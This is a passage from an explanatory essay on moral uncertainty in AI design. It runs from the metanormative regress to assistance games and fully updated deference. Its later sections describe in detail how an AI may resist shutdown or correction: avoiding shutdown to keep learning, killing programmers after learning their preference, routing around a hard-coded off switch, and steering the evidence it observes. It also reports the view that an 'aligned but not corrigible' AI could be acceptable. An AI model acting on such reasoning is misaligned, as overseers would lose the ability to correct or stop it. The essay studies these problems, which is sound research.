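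It could apply the same two rules again, one level up. Before it can add up their scores it has to put them on a common scale, because an expected value and a Borda score are different kinds of number. Range scaling gives these results:

| Policy | Expected choiceworthiness, rescaled | Borda count, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid expansion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow expansion | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
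| No expansion | 0.67 | 1 | 0.83 |

Adding the scores at this level favours no expansion, although it favoured slow expansion one level down. A Borda count of the two rankings gives a tie between slow expansion and no expansion. If the AI is unsure which of these second-level methods is right, it needs a third-level rule, and it may be unsure about that too. This series of higher-level questions, which starts when one is unsure how to act under moral uncertainty, is called the metanormative regress.

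Going up more levels doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the AI has a credence of 0.55 in adding and 0.45 in the Borda count at every level, and rescales the scores each time.

| Level | Adding chooses | Borda count chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow expansion | No expansion |
| 2 | No expansion | Slow expansion |
| 3 | Slow expansion | No expansion |
| 4 | No expansion | Slow expansion |

The two rules keep swapping policies at every later level. If the AI stops at some level and follows the rule with the higher credence, it expands slowly after an odd number of levels and doesn't expand after an even number.

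Most philosophers who write about the regress ask what an agent with such doubts should rationally do. Even with an answer, the designers may still not know what to build.

### Norms that apply whatever one believes

Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress* (2024), turns the regress into an argument about norms of rationality. According to internalism, a norm of this kind applies only to agents who believe it strongly enough, or who believe what it implies about the choice they face. The argument against internalism goes roughly as follows:

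1. An agent may rationally choose an option only if some true norm that applies to her permits it.
2. On internalism, if she has any credence in a rival norm that forbids the option, she needs a higher norm that permits her to act despite her doubt, and that higher norm has to apply to her as well.
3. At every level, a reasonable agent has at least a little credence in some norm that forbids the option.
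4. So if internalism is true, a reasonable agent can never rationally choose anything.

Since the last step is absurd, Tarsney concludes that at least one norm applies to all agents, including those who reject it. This view is called normative externalism.

The argument is about an imaginary agent with unlimited reasoning ability, who can't use lack of time as an excuse. Tarsney extends the conclusion to ordinary agents, arguing that their rational choices should come closer to hers as thinking takes less time and effort. The regress also starts only if the norms disagree. If every norm the agent has some credence in permits an option, she can choose it without going to a higher level. In the example at the start of this section, both rules rank rapid expansion last at every level, so the AI can reject that policy without settling which rule is right. Only the choice between slow expansion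 and no expansion depends on the regress.

In one of several internalist replies, Andrew Sepielli distinguishes a doubt that a person merely has from one that she feels while deciding. He wouldn't bet his life on what the strings of a guitar are, so he has some doubt, but he can play a chord on one without thinking about it, whereas on a banjo he has to try. Perhaps an agent may act on a norm so long as she doesn't feel her doubts about it while deciding. But Sepielli concedes that this explains only how people manage to act, not whether they handle moral risk responsibly. The reply is even less useful for an AI, which may register no doubt about its rule because nobody programmed it to.

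Another reply lets an agent ignore rival norms if her credence in them falls below a low threshold. This might work when the AI is 99% sure of its rule, but not when it is evenly split. An internalist could also say that there is a separate "ought" for each level and no overall "ought" to settle conflicts between them. That doesn't help a designer, because the AI can carry out only one policy.

Tarsney has another argument for externalism that doesn't involve a regress. A general theory of rationality applies to everyone, so it must apply to people who think it is false. An internalist could avoid this by holding that people are never wrong about what is rational for them, for example because an act is rationally required only if the agent thinks it probably is. But then someone with a credence of 0.47 that she is required to keep a promise could conclude with certainty that she isn't. It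 would also be hard to say what her beliefs about rationality are about, since only the beliefs themselves would make them true. This argument seems stronger than the regress argument because it works just as well for agents who have little time to think.

### Leaving moral doubt out of it

The simplest kind of externalism applies to moral theories themselves. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden argue that people ought to do what the true moral theory requires, whatever they believe about it. If they are right, there is no special rule for acting under moral uncertainty, and the regress never starts.

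Tarsney objects, using a case from Abelard Podgorski. An agent has equal credence in two theories and must choose between a safe option, worth 0, and a risky one that leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. On the first theory, A is worth 1 and B is worth −2, and on the second theory the values are reversed. The risky option has an expected value of −0.5 on each theory, so the agent should choose the safe option whichever theory is true.

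But suppose that A will happen if the first theory is true and B will happen if the second is, as might be the case if an infallible moral adviser had already arranged the outcome. The risky option is then certain to be worth 1. Under first-order externalism, the agent should still choose the safe option, even though she knows it is worse. An agent who maximizes expected choiceworthiness takes the link between the theories and the outcomes into account and chooses the risky option.

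Designers might not worry much about this case, because infallible moral advisers are rare. A more practical problem is that they can't program an AI to follow the true moral theory without knowing which theory that is. They could program it to follow the theory they believe, but that would remove the protection that moral uncertainty was meant to provide.

### Tarsney's escape plan

Tarsney accepts that some norm has to apply whatever people believe, but argues that it needn't be a moral theory. He chooses the enkratic principle, which in its simplest form requires you to do whatever you are certain you have most reason to do. For uncertain agents, he uses maximizing expected choiceworthiness as a working version of the principle.

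On this view, what is rational for an agent depends on her beliefs about moral reasons but not on her beliefs about rationality. The governing AI's doubts about welfare and consent affect what it should do because they concern what counts for or against expansion. Its credence in the Borda count makes no difference, because that is a belief about how to respond to reasons. The AI should therefore choose slow expansion, and the regress stops before reaching a third level.

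It may seem unfair to take one kind of doubt seriously and ignore the other, but Tarsney replies that rationality and moral reasons are different concepts. Someone can believe that an option is irrational without believing that anything counts against it. The distinction is reasonable but less convincing for doubts about particular rules. A person might reject expected choiceworthiness because she thinks a theory she barely believes shouldn't control her life. She would probably say that she has found a reason not to do what that theory recommends. Tarsney would have to say that she is mistaken about rationality and that her view doesn't affect what she should do.

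The plan also leaves open which version of the principle is correct. Tarsney uses expected choiceworthiness mainly because it is familiar, and is inclined to favour a weaker principle called stochastic dominance, which forbids an option only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach each degree of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach at least one. With range scaling, not expanding has a 0.6 chance of being worth 1 and rapid expansion has a 0.4 chance, while both are otherwise worth 0, so the principle forbids rapid expansion. Slow expansion is certain to be worth 0.7, so it neither dominates not expanding nor is dominated by it, and the AI may choose either.

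Tarsney believes the two principles agree surprisingly closely under normal conditions, when an agent is also unsure about many other things. In this simplified case they don't, so a designer would have to choose between them or add a tiebreaker.

The exchange rate between theories is also uncertain, and expected choiceworthiness can't rank most options without one. Tarsney suggests treating doubts about the rate as doubts between amplified versions of a theory, which moves the uncertainty into the credences, where the enkratic principle applies. But, as in the two-envelopes problem, the average then depends on which theory's unit is held fixed, and the AI's choice can too. Stopping the regress about rules therefore doesn't determine what the AI will do until somebody settles which unit to hold fixed.

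The plan is attractive as an account of rationality because it lets people act sensibly without first solving decision theory. But copying it directly into an AI would be dangerous, even though an agent can be rational in ignoring doubts about its rule. If the designers install a bad rule by mistake, an AI that gives no weight to such doubts will keep following it, even after learning of excellent arguments against it.

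### When the levels converge

Some philosophers hope the regress will end without anyone having to declare one norm beyond doubt. If the rules disagree less at each level, the scores may approach a single answer.

Suppose one rule scores an option at 1 and another scores it at 0. At each higher level, the more generous rule weights the two scores from the level below by 0.6 and 0.4, and the more cautious rule weights them by 0.3 and 0.7.

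| Level | Generous rule | Cautious rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.444 | 0.417 | 0.027 |

If the generous rule gives its own previous score a weight of *a*, and the cautious rule gives that same score a weight of *b*, the gap shrinks by a factor of *a* − *b* each time. With scores of *x* and *y*, the quantity *bx* + (1 − *a*)*y* stays the same from one level to the next. Since both scores approach the same number, and they start at 1 and 0, that number must be

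*b* / (1 − *a* + *b*).

Here the limit is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the generous rule's weights change to 0.8 and 0.2, the limit becomes 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. An alternative that both rules score at 0.5 would beat the option under the original weights and lose to it under the new ones. The regress ends in a definite answer both times, but the answer depends on weights that nobody has justified.

The strongest mathematical results of this kind come from the economist Philip Trammell. Tarsney regards them as the most promising support for convergence. One of Trammell's theorems guarantees that an option's scores converge over infinitely many levels if all of the following hold:

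- The agent has credence in only finitely many rules.
- Each rule gives every option a numerical score in every case, and all the scores share one scale.
- Small changes in the scores a rule receives make only small changes in the scores it gives.
- When the scores from the level below differ, the option's score must lie strictly between the highest and the lowest of them.
- The correct rule is the same at every level, so the agent's credences in the rules are too.

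The example with the limit of 3/7 can meet these conditions, but its weights need an explanation, because a rule in Trammell's framework receives only scores and their probabilities. Suppose the generous rule is expected choiceworthiness, with a credence of 0.6, and the cautious rule, with a credence of 0.4, takes the midpoint between the expected score and the lowest score. The generous rule then gives the two scores weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the cautious rule halves the first weight, which gives 0.3 and 0.7. The starting scores of 1 and 0 could come from two equally credible moral theories that score the option at 3 and −1, since the expected score is 1 and the midpoint between 1 and −1 is 0.

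In this version, the designers can't use the credences to change one rule's weights without changing the other's. Raising the credence in the generous rule to 0.8 gives that rule weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but also changes the cautious rule's weights to 0.4 and 0.6. The limit is then 2/3 instead of 0.6. The option still loses to a guaranteed 0.5 with the lower credence and beats it with the higher one, so the designers' initial confidence in a rule determines the result even when every condition of the theorem holds.

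### When they don't

Several well-known rules don't meet the theorem's conditions. My Favourite Theory uses one theory's score unchanged, so it doesn't compromise between the highest and lowest scores. Borda scores can jump when a tiny change in a theory's score reverses a ranking, and they aren't on the same scale as expected choiceworthiness. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the governing AI's uncertainty between the Borda count and expected choiceworthiness, which never settled when the credences were 0.55 and 0.45.

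That example works by rescaling the scores at every level. William MacAskill has described another case in which rescaling makes the answers alternate forever. Trammell replies that the scores at all levels are claims about the same quantity, so nobody may rescale one level separately. This would rule out the alternation, but a designer who wants to include the Borda count would still need to say how many units of choiceworthiness a Borda point equals.

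A rule that allows no trade-offs can also dominate the whole series. Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.99 in expected choiceworthiness and 0.01 in maximin, which judges an option by its lowest score. One option is worth 1 on a theory with a credence of 0.99 and 0 on a theory with a credence of 0.01. Maximin always scores this option at 0. Expected choiceworthiness scores it at 0.99 at the first level, about 0.98 at the second and about 0.97 at the third. By level 917 the score is below 0.0001, so an AI that goes that far will prefer an alternative that is certain to be worth only 0.0001.

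This is a new form of fanaticism, since 1% of the AI's credence controls the result without any claim of enormous stakes. Adding a little credence in maximax, which judges an option by its highest score, doesn't restore the balance. Maximax scores the option at 1 at every level and maximin scores it at 0, so the range of scores never shrinks.

Trammell takes these cases seriously and notes that the rules needn't compromise at every level, as long as they all do so often enough. But the AI then has to be certain that no stubborn rule could be right at the levels where compromise is needed. So convergence also depends on certainty about how rules must behave, though not about which rule is correct. Tarsney thinks an agent with unlimited reasoning would probably have some credence in infinitely many rules with no limit on the scores they give, which can prevent convergence even if all the rules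 compromise.

The scores can also keep getting closer without meeting. If the rules change from level to level, the gap might shrink by a quarter, then by a ninth of what remains, then by a sixteenth, and so on. Over infinitely many levels it falls only to half its original size. Trammell has another theorem for such cases. It allows levels beyond all the finite ones, where a further rule can act on the remaining gap. The rules must still compromise, but they needn't be the same at every level or respond smoothly to changes in the scores. However, no machine can reach these further levels by working through the finite ones one at a time.

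### Stopping at a chosen level

A designer could tell the AI to consider three levels and then follow the rule with the highest credence. People do something like this when they think about a hard choice for an evening and then make up their minds. Sepielli thinks that if an agent has to act on an uncertain rule, doing so at a higher level is better, since the agent has at least taken more of its doubts into account.

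This is fairly plausible when the scores are converging. In the example with the limit of 3/7, the gap is less than 0.01 at the fifth level, so most choices won't change after that. But some can change before then. If an alternative is certain to be worth 0.45, an AI that stops at the third level and follows the generous rule will prefer the original option, which that rule scores at 0.48. At the fourth level, both rules score the original option below 0.45, so the AI will prefer the alternative.

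A close enough comparison stays unresolved at every finite level. Trammell gives a case in which an option is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and the agent is evenly split between expected choiceworthiness and the midpoint rule. By the formula above, the limit is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. If the alternative is certain to be worth 1/3, the two options are equal in the limit, but the two rules rank them in opposite orders at every finite level. An AI can find the tie by solving the equation, but not by checking one level after another.

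When the scores don't converge, there is little reason to trust a higher level more. The AI that alternates between slow expansion and no expansion has considered more doubts at level 100 than at level 99, but its choice is no better supported. A fixed stopping level still lets people predict and check what the AI will do, and it may be the only option for an AI with limited time, such as the robot in the burning hospital. Designers who use one should test whether stopping one level earlier or later would change the decision.

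### The designers' own regress

Designers can face a regress even if nobody is uncertain. In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson (2025) considers AI systems whose moral decisions affect people who disagree about which decisions are right and which methods would produce them. Robinson holds that the designers of such systems should avoid arbitrary choices, and shows that this leads to a regress like the one about higher-order uncertainty.

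Suppose half the citizens want the governing AI to maximize expected choiceworthiness and the other half want it to use a Borda count. If the designers pick one, the people who wanted the other can fairly ask why. The designers might hold a referendum on the rule, but some citizens may think that experts should choose it, or that a bare majority is too small for such a decision. If the designers ignore these objections, their choice of a referendum looks arbitrary. Otherwise, they need a method for choosing the method. This regress can arise even if every citizen is completely certain of their own view.

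Robinson argues that the existing strategies for stopping the philosophers' regress stop it in places that are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and she proposes a strategy for designers that she thinks is better. The answers discussed so far could fail in these ways. Designers who stop at the enkratic principle can explain why they think it applies to everyone, but a citizen who rejects it will think they have just imposed their favourite norm. Relying on convergence avoids picking a favourite, but the designers would have to find out what people believe about rules for combining rules, and hardly anyone has views on that. Even if they could find out, one citizen's credences might lead to 3/7 and another's to 2/3, and the designers would then need a rule for combining those results.

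Robinson's earlier work on moral disagreement lists several possible neutral grounds for choosing a method, including mutual acceptance, predictability, safety, fair procedure and closeness to moral truth. These grounds can support either a political solution, such as a vote, or an attempt to find the moral truth, so they don't settle the choice. In Robinson's view, building an AI that makes moral decisions always carries moral risk, and adopting one kind of solution means taking a stand.

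If that is right, we can't expect a stopping point to be neutral. Designers can still avoid being arbitrary in a weaker sense, by giving reasons for their choice that critics can examine. That may be enough for a system that allocates parking permits, where people can change the rule next year. It is much less reassuring when an AI is deciding whether to found settlements that will last for centuries, because the people who lose the argument may never get a chance to reverse the decision.

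Designers also have doubts that an individual deciding for herself doesn't have. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* allows that maximizing expected choiceworthiness may be acceptable for individuals, but argues that artificial agents introduce a second type of uncertainty. Only moral views that somebody can formally specify get any weight, so people with holistic attitudes, who resist breaking a decision into separate features, may have no say. The agent may also misinterpret the action it is judging. For example, it might conclude that people have agreed to a settlement plan because its software treats silence as consent. Higher-level rules won't detect the mistake if every level receives the same wrong description.

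Even an AI that is certain of its rule can need another setting. Trammell points out that the result may depend on whether an agent combines factual and moral doubts together or one after the other. Suppose an AI judges every option by its second-lowest score, and a policy has these scores:

| Theory | Good harvest | Average harvest | Poor harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 4 |
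| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the AI applies the rule to all nine scores at once, the policy gets a 2. If it applies the rule first to the harvests under each theory and then to the three results, each result is 4 and so is the final score. An alternative worth 3 in every case would therefore beat the policy only under the first method. With fixed, independent probabilities, expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer under both methods, which is a modest practical reason for designers to prefer it.

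### Learning norms at every level

In 2020 Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different response to the endless levels: building systems that can learn at all of them. People can tell such a system that an answer was bad, that it learned the wrong lesson from their earlier corrections, or that it judges poorly which lessons are right. None of this feedback is perfect, so Demski thinks a system shouldn't treat any level as beyond correction. Since it can't get separate training for infinitely many levels, it has to apply what it learns at one level to the others.

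Demski's proposal is compatible with Tarsney's plan, even though Tarsney exempts one norm from the agent's doubts. Tarsney describes what makes a choice rational given the agent's beliefs at the time, while Demski describes a system that people can go on correcting. An AI could act on expected choiceworthiness before resolving its doubts about that rule, and still let people replace the rule later. For a governing AI, this combination seems better than either idea alone, because the AI can always act and a mistake in its rule needn't be permanent.

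Trammell's condition that the correct rule is the same at every level helps the scores converge, but an AI that shares lessons between levels would also repeat a bad rule at every level. If it learns from a few housing cases that majorities should prevail over minorities, and applies that lesson to disputes about how it should learn, it will give less weight to the minority's complaints about the lesson itself.

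*A Regress Argument Concerning Autonomous Self-Correction in AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for agents that repair their own failures. Such an agent has to assess its performance, but the assessment is another task it can fail at. If it must also repair faulty assessments, it needs a way to assess those repairs, and no finite system can complete the series. Ways to stop the regress include relying on feedback from the environment, treating some abilities as basic, tolerating imperfect repair, and revising the idea of self-repair so that the regress doesn't arise, but each has a drawback.

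Environmental feedback works well for many practical tasks. A robot that tries to open a door can see whether the door is open, even if its account of its own performance is wrong. A governing AI that gives consent too little weight won't get such a clear signal, because its houses will stand and its harvests may be good even if it moved people against their will. Those people can complain, but their complaints, however many, will correct the AI only if its learning code treats them as evidence of a mistake rather than as an expected side effect of a good policy.

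## Letting the AI learn the settings for itself

Designers who can't defend a particular credence or exchange rate could leave both open and let the AI work them out from evidence about people. The governing AI might start unsure whether one person's agreement is worth two months of good life or twenty years. It would then narrow the range by watching how people choose, vote and complain. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) compares the idea to telling an AI to pursue whatever goal is written in a sealed envelope. The AI can't look inside, but when people object to what it does, it learns that its guess was wrong.

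The usual formal model is an assistance game, in which a person and an AI work towards the same reward. Only the person knows the reward function, so the AI has to infer it from what the person does. Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, has promoted this approach as a way to build AI systems that accept correction.

### What counts as evidence

Suppose 300 of a town's 1,000 residents refuse to move to make room for a reservoir. Their refusals might show that moving people without their agreement is a serious wrong, or only that people dislike upheaval or are holding out for more compensation. To learn anything about values from the refusals, the AI needs a rule that connects what it observes to the values it is trying to learn. This rule is the meta-utility function, a fixed specification of which utility function counts as correct in each possible world.

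Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes out how such an agent scores an action *a* after seeing evidence *e*:

Σ P(*w* | *e*, *a*) × [Σ P(*C*(*u*) | *w*) × *u*(*w*)].

The outer sum runs over possible worlds *w*, and the inner sum runs over candidate utility functions *u*. The first probability is the agent's factual belief about which world it is in. The designers supply the second, which is the probability that *u* is the correct function if *w* is the actual world. "Correct" means only what the agent's program treats as correct, so the formula works the same way for a good specification and a bad one.

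If one team treats refusals as evidence that consent matters and another treats them as bargaining, their AIs could therefore form different credences from the same 300 refusals, and more refusals would only widen the gap.

### Why the AI at first accepts correction

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) retells an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves a booking worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses, for a value of 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 18. A 2017 theorem by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others shows more generally that leaving the decision to the person is always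 better than acting alone if she chooses rationally and the AI thinks its plan could be either good or bad for her.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work, applies similar reasoning to shutdown. In its example, an AI gives each of three candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, a one-third probability of being correct. No outcome is close to the best on all three. The AI believes that people, left to themselves, would do fairly well by whichever function is correct. It starts to favour U₁ and acts on it, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It takes this as a sign that U₁ is wrong, and now gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each.

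With some invented scores, its options look like this:

| Option | Score if U₂ is correct | Score if U₃ is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pursuing U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Pursue the average of U₂ and U₃ | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The AI should let people shut it down. In general, it prefers shutdown to the best compromise when

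½U₂(*m*) + ½U₃(*m*) < ½U₂(*v*₂) + ½U₃(*v*₃),

where *m* is the outcome of pursuing the average, and *v*₂ and *v*₃ are what people would achieve if U₂ or U₃ were correct. People needn't be as capable as the AI, which could score 100 if it knew the right function. They only have to beat its best compromise.

That condition can fail when a good compromise exists. In Arbital's example, an AI that is unsure whether paperclips or staples are valuable could fill half the universe with each, which would probably score better on average than anything people would do. The governing AI has a good compromise too, since slow expansion scores 0.7 on both theories after range scaling. If people acting alone would achieve only 0.65 on the correct theory, the AI would have a reason to resist shutdown from the start. A good compromise protects people from an AI that would choose the wrong theory, but it also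 gives the AI less reason to let people decide.

### Why the prospect of learning more weakens that reason

The table leaves out a sixth option, in which the AI avoids being shut down, studies people to learn which function is correct, and then pursues that function. If the AI expects to identify the right function 90% of the time and to score 0 otherwise, this option has an expected score of 90, against 70 for shutting down. With these scores, the AI will resist shutdown whenever it expects to be right more than 70% of the time.

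This is the problem of fully updated deference. The AI defers because people know something it doesn't, so it loses its reason to defer once it has learned what they know. It can resist shutdown even before then, because an AI that expects to learn the answer later already has a reason to keep itself running now.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the danger with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its programmers try to shut it down and point out that without them it will never be sure of the colour. It asks what their favourite colour is, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about what people wanted and learned the truth from them, but it was uncertain only about the colour.

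### Doubts that no observation can settle

Designers might try to rule out the sixth option by making the AI believe it can never find out which function is correct. Arbital explains why this also undermines deference. The AI has a reason to defer to people only if they would pursue U₂ in worlds where U₂ is correct and U₃ in worlds where U₃ is. But then the AI can learn which function is correct by watching what they do. If people would behave the same way in both worlds and still score well on both functions, a capable AI could probably find a compromise that scores even better.

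If the doubt has no connection to anything observable, the AI has no reason to defer at all. Once it has learned everything it can, it acts on a single averaged function,

U = Σ P(*i*) × Uᵢ,

where P(*i*) is the remaining probability of each candidate. An AI that was certain of a single theory with the averaged scores would choose the same expansion policy, and would have just as much reason to resist anyone who tried to change it.

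*Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a forum post, concludes that an agent's caution comes from expecting to learn about its utility function, rather than from being uncertain about it. The post measures this expected learning by how much the agent expects its beliefs to change. If two functions each have a credence of 0.5 and one observation will show which is correct, the expected gain is one bit. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.47 bits. If no observation can help tell the functions apart, the gain is zero, even when the agent is evenly split.

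This is especially awkward for moral uncertainty, because learning more facts may not settle a moral doubt. If facts can't settle the governing AI's doubt about welfare and consent, the doubt can still lead to compromises such as slow expansion, but it gives the AI no reason to listen when people object. Designers can make people's considered reactions count as evidence for one theory or the other, but then they have to get that part of the meta-utility function right.

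### The same argument one level up

Let *T* be the utility function that the AI would act on after gathering all the evidence it could reasonably get. The meta-utility function and that evidence together determine *T*, even if nobody knows *T* yet.

Suppose the designers specify that the right weight for consent is whatever people would pay to avoid being moved. The AI may be very unsure of the figure at the start, but it has no doubt that this is the way to find it. Poor residents can't pay much, so after studying the whole population the AI concludes that one person's agreement is worth two months of good life. The designers see their mistake and try to install a different rule, based on what people say after discussing real cases, which would give a figure of ten years. The AI's current rule implies that an AI with the new rule would give up a lot of welfare to respect refusals that hardly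 matter. It therefore has the same reason to prevent the change as an AI whose programmers had simply typed in "two months".

The designers could give the AI several meta-utility functions and a probability for each. But the AI would then need another fixed rule for what counts as evidence for each function, and that rule could also be wrong, much as in the philosophical regress.

According to Arbital, a solution would require the AI to treat an attempt to shut it down as a sign that its final conclusions will be wrong, however carefully it reasons and even after it takes this sign into account. Ordinary agents instead revise their beliefs in light of new evidence and then trust the revised beliefs. Arbital compares the problem to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which you must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever you choose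 will be wrong. Some unusual decision theories can represent that situation, but it isn't clear that any of them would help in designing an AI.

### What the two sides dispute

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, argued that fully updated deference isn't a strong objection to making AI systems uncertain about their utility functions. In Arbital's example, none of the three candidate utility functions matches what people value. Supporters of the approach would regard this as a mistake in the AI's prior, its starting probabilities. If one of the candidates is people's true utility function, and the AI resists shutdown because it could better satisfy that function, then its resistance is good for people, provided its beliefs are accurate. Vendrov thinks the argument combines two other problems. Priors may be misspecified, and developers who take care to give their systems accurate beliefs may lose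 out to developers who care only about results.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered that many people want an off switch because they expect to get the prior wrong, or think the available data can't identify human values. Assuming a correct prior leaves out the problem that worries them. For them, the argument shows that uncertainty doesn't solve that problem, because an AI that has learned everything it can will act on whatever its learning procedure produced. Christiano allows that uncertainty could still be useful for a while if AI systems are far from having learned that much.

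Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raises different reservations in a comment on *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*. Shah doesn't find the deference problem very compelling, but thinks it is hard to write down a set of utility functions that is guaranteed to include the true one. Shah also thinks it is hard to interpret observations correctly, because the probability of an observation given a utility function isn't a fact about the world that the AI could check. The two teams with the 300 refusals have this second problem. If someone solved both problems, Shah would accept an AI that prevented people from shutting it down. Shah calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible", meaning that it has the right values but doesn't let people correct it.

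Russell made a similar point about priors in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Astral Codex Ten published. He said the paperclip AI could exist only if its designers gave zero probability to everything except paperclips in three colours. He also argued that a near miss would be acceptable, because an AI that gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had would probably still do far better for them than they could do alone.

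Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than a full description of them, and that looking for such a rule is therefore progress towards an AI that doesn't need correcting. But he doesn't see the search as progress towards making an AI that lets people correct it, and he expects any rule we currently know how to state to end up far from human values.

Vendrov, Christiano and Shah agree that if the prior includes the truth and the AI interprets evidence correctly, its resistance to shutdown needn't harm people. They also agree that if the prior or the interpretation is badly wrong, being uncertain at the start won't make the AI correctable after it has learned all it can. They still disagree about how likely such errors are, how much harm a small one would do, and how soon AI systems will have learned enough for this to matter.

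Russell's 99.9% is less reassuring than it sounds because it describes the outcome, not the accuracy of the learned function. A function could match people's values on 999 of 1,000 options but hugely overrate the remaining one, and an AI looking for the highest score would choose that option.

### Small errors and misleading signals

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a single programming error can do. In its example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact about a person's values that only she knows. The two values are equally likely, and the AI has the right probabilities. But there is a 10% chance that its code contains a sign error, which makes it count the −50 as 54. A faulty AI takes the risky action whatever she tells it, even if she tells it to shut down. In 5% of cases, the AI is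 faulty and the risky action is worth −50. This lowers her expected result by 2.5, and nothing she can do makes that result positive.

If the designers hard-code the AI to obey the shutdown instruction, the human overseeing it can get an expected result of 0.9. But the faulty version of the AI will avoid the point where the instruction works if it has a route around it. Carey notes that errors in the prior could cause the same problem.

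An AI can also stop deferring when its model of people is accurate, because people sometimes send misleading signals. Neth changes the hotel example so that Rob is 90% sure Alice will like the hotel, with values from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5. Suppose that with probability ε Alice's answer doesn't reflect what she really wants, perhaps because she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. With the original range of −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, and Rob asks unless ε is above about 31%.

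The prior therefore determines how much human error the AI will tolerate before it stops deferring. Neth points out that the off-switch model was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, but that specifying a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. Rob would still choose to hear Alice's answer if it were free to ignore it, but that arrangement wouldn't be much of a safeguard.

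In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) find that an AI may have a reason not to defer even if the person is perfectly rational and the AI shares her goals. In their example, only the person knows which version of an operating system she has, and only the AI knows which version some file-deletion code is for. Running old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. Running new code is worth −5 on the old system and 5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. If the AI always asks, the best expected result is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the expected result is 1.75. In some games, giving the person more information makes the AI defer less.

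More data about people doesn't remove every ambiguity either. The model behind preference training often includes a number for how carefully a person chooses, and it multiplies the gap in value between the options by that number. A gap of 2 with a care level of 1 produces the same choices as a gap of 1 with a care level of 2. So the AI can't tell from choices alone whether people who object to being moved feel strongly and choose carelessly, or feel half as strongly and choose carefully. Yet the exchange rate depends on how strongly they feel. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which errors several standard models of behaviour can tolerate. It concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate ambiguity and misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

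Recent work on assistance games has made them much more practical but generally takes the prior as given. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with around ten or fewer in earlier work, but draws them from a distribution that the researchers define in advance. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that the person and the robot both know the prior. Even a list of 10⁴⁰⁰ goals can leave out the right one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that every candidate could be wrong, because assistance games leave open which utility function a person has but assume that she has one. If some values can't be traded off against each other, she has no such function.

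### Steering the evidence

An AI that can influence what it observes, instead of only observing people, may have a reason to steer itself towards values that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. The AI could question people when they are tired, choose whom to ask, or use leading examples.

In Armstrong's main example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, an agent is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which value is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because their expected score is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the cake's is only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths. A badly designed agent judges both results by its present, evenly split values, which gives an average of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. This is less than the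 1.5 it expects without asking, so it doesn't ask.

The formula that scores each world by the values that are correct in that world fixes this. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But a subtler fault remains if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it knows that it will hear "cake is moral", but its program doesn't change its values until it hears this. Asking now leads to one cake and a score of 1, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so it would avoid asking. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to ask, and would even give up something to make sure it could.

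Armstrong's remedy is a condition called conservation of expected ethics, which requires an agent's present credence in a set of values to equal the average credence it expects to have later, whatever it does in the meantime. An agent that knows it will hear "cake is moral" must therefore value cake already. But this condition isn't quite enough. Suppose an agent can produce three of an easy option or one of a hard option. It doesn't know whether cakes or deaths will be the easy option, but it expects to hear that the hard one is moral. Its expected credence in each stays at 0.5, but it still prefers not to hear the message, because hearing it would lead the agent to produce one thing instead of three. The condition must also hold given any particular fact, such as that cakes are easy. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets this stronger condition.

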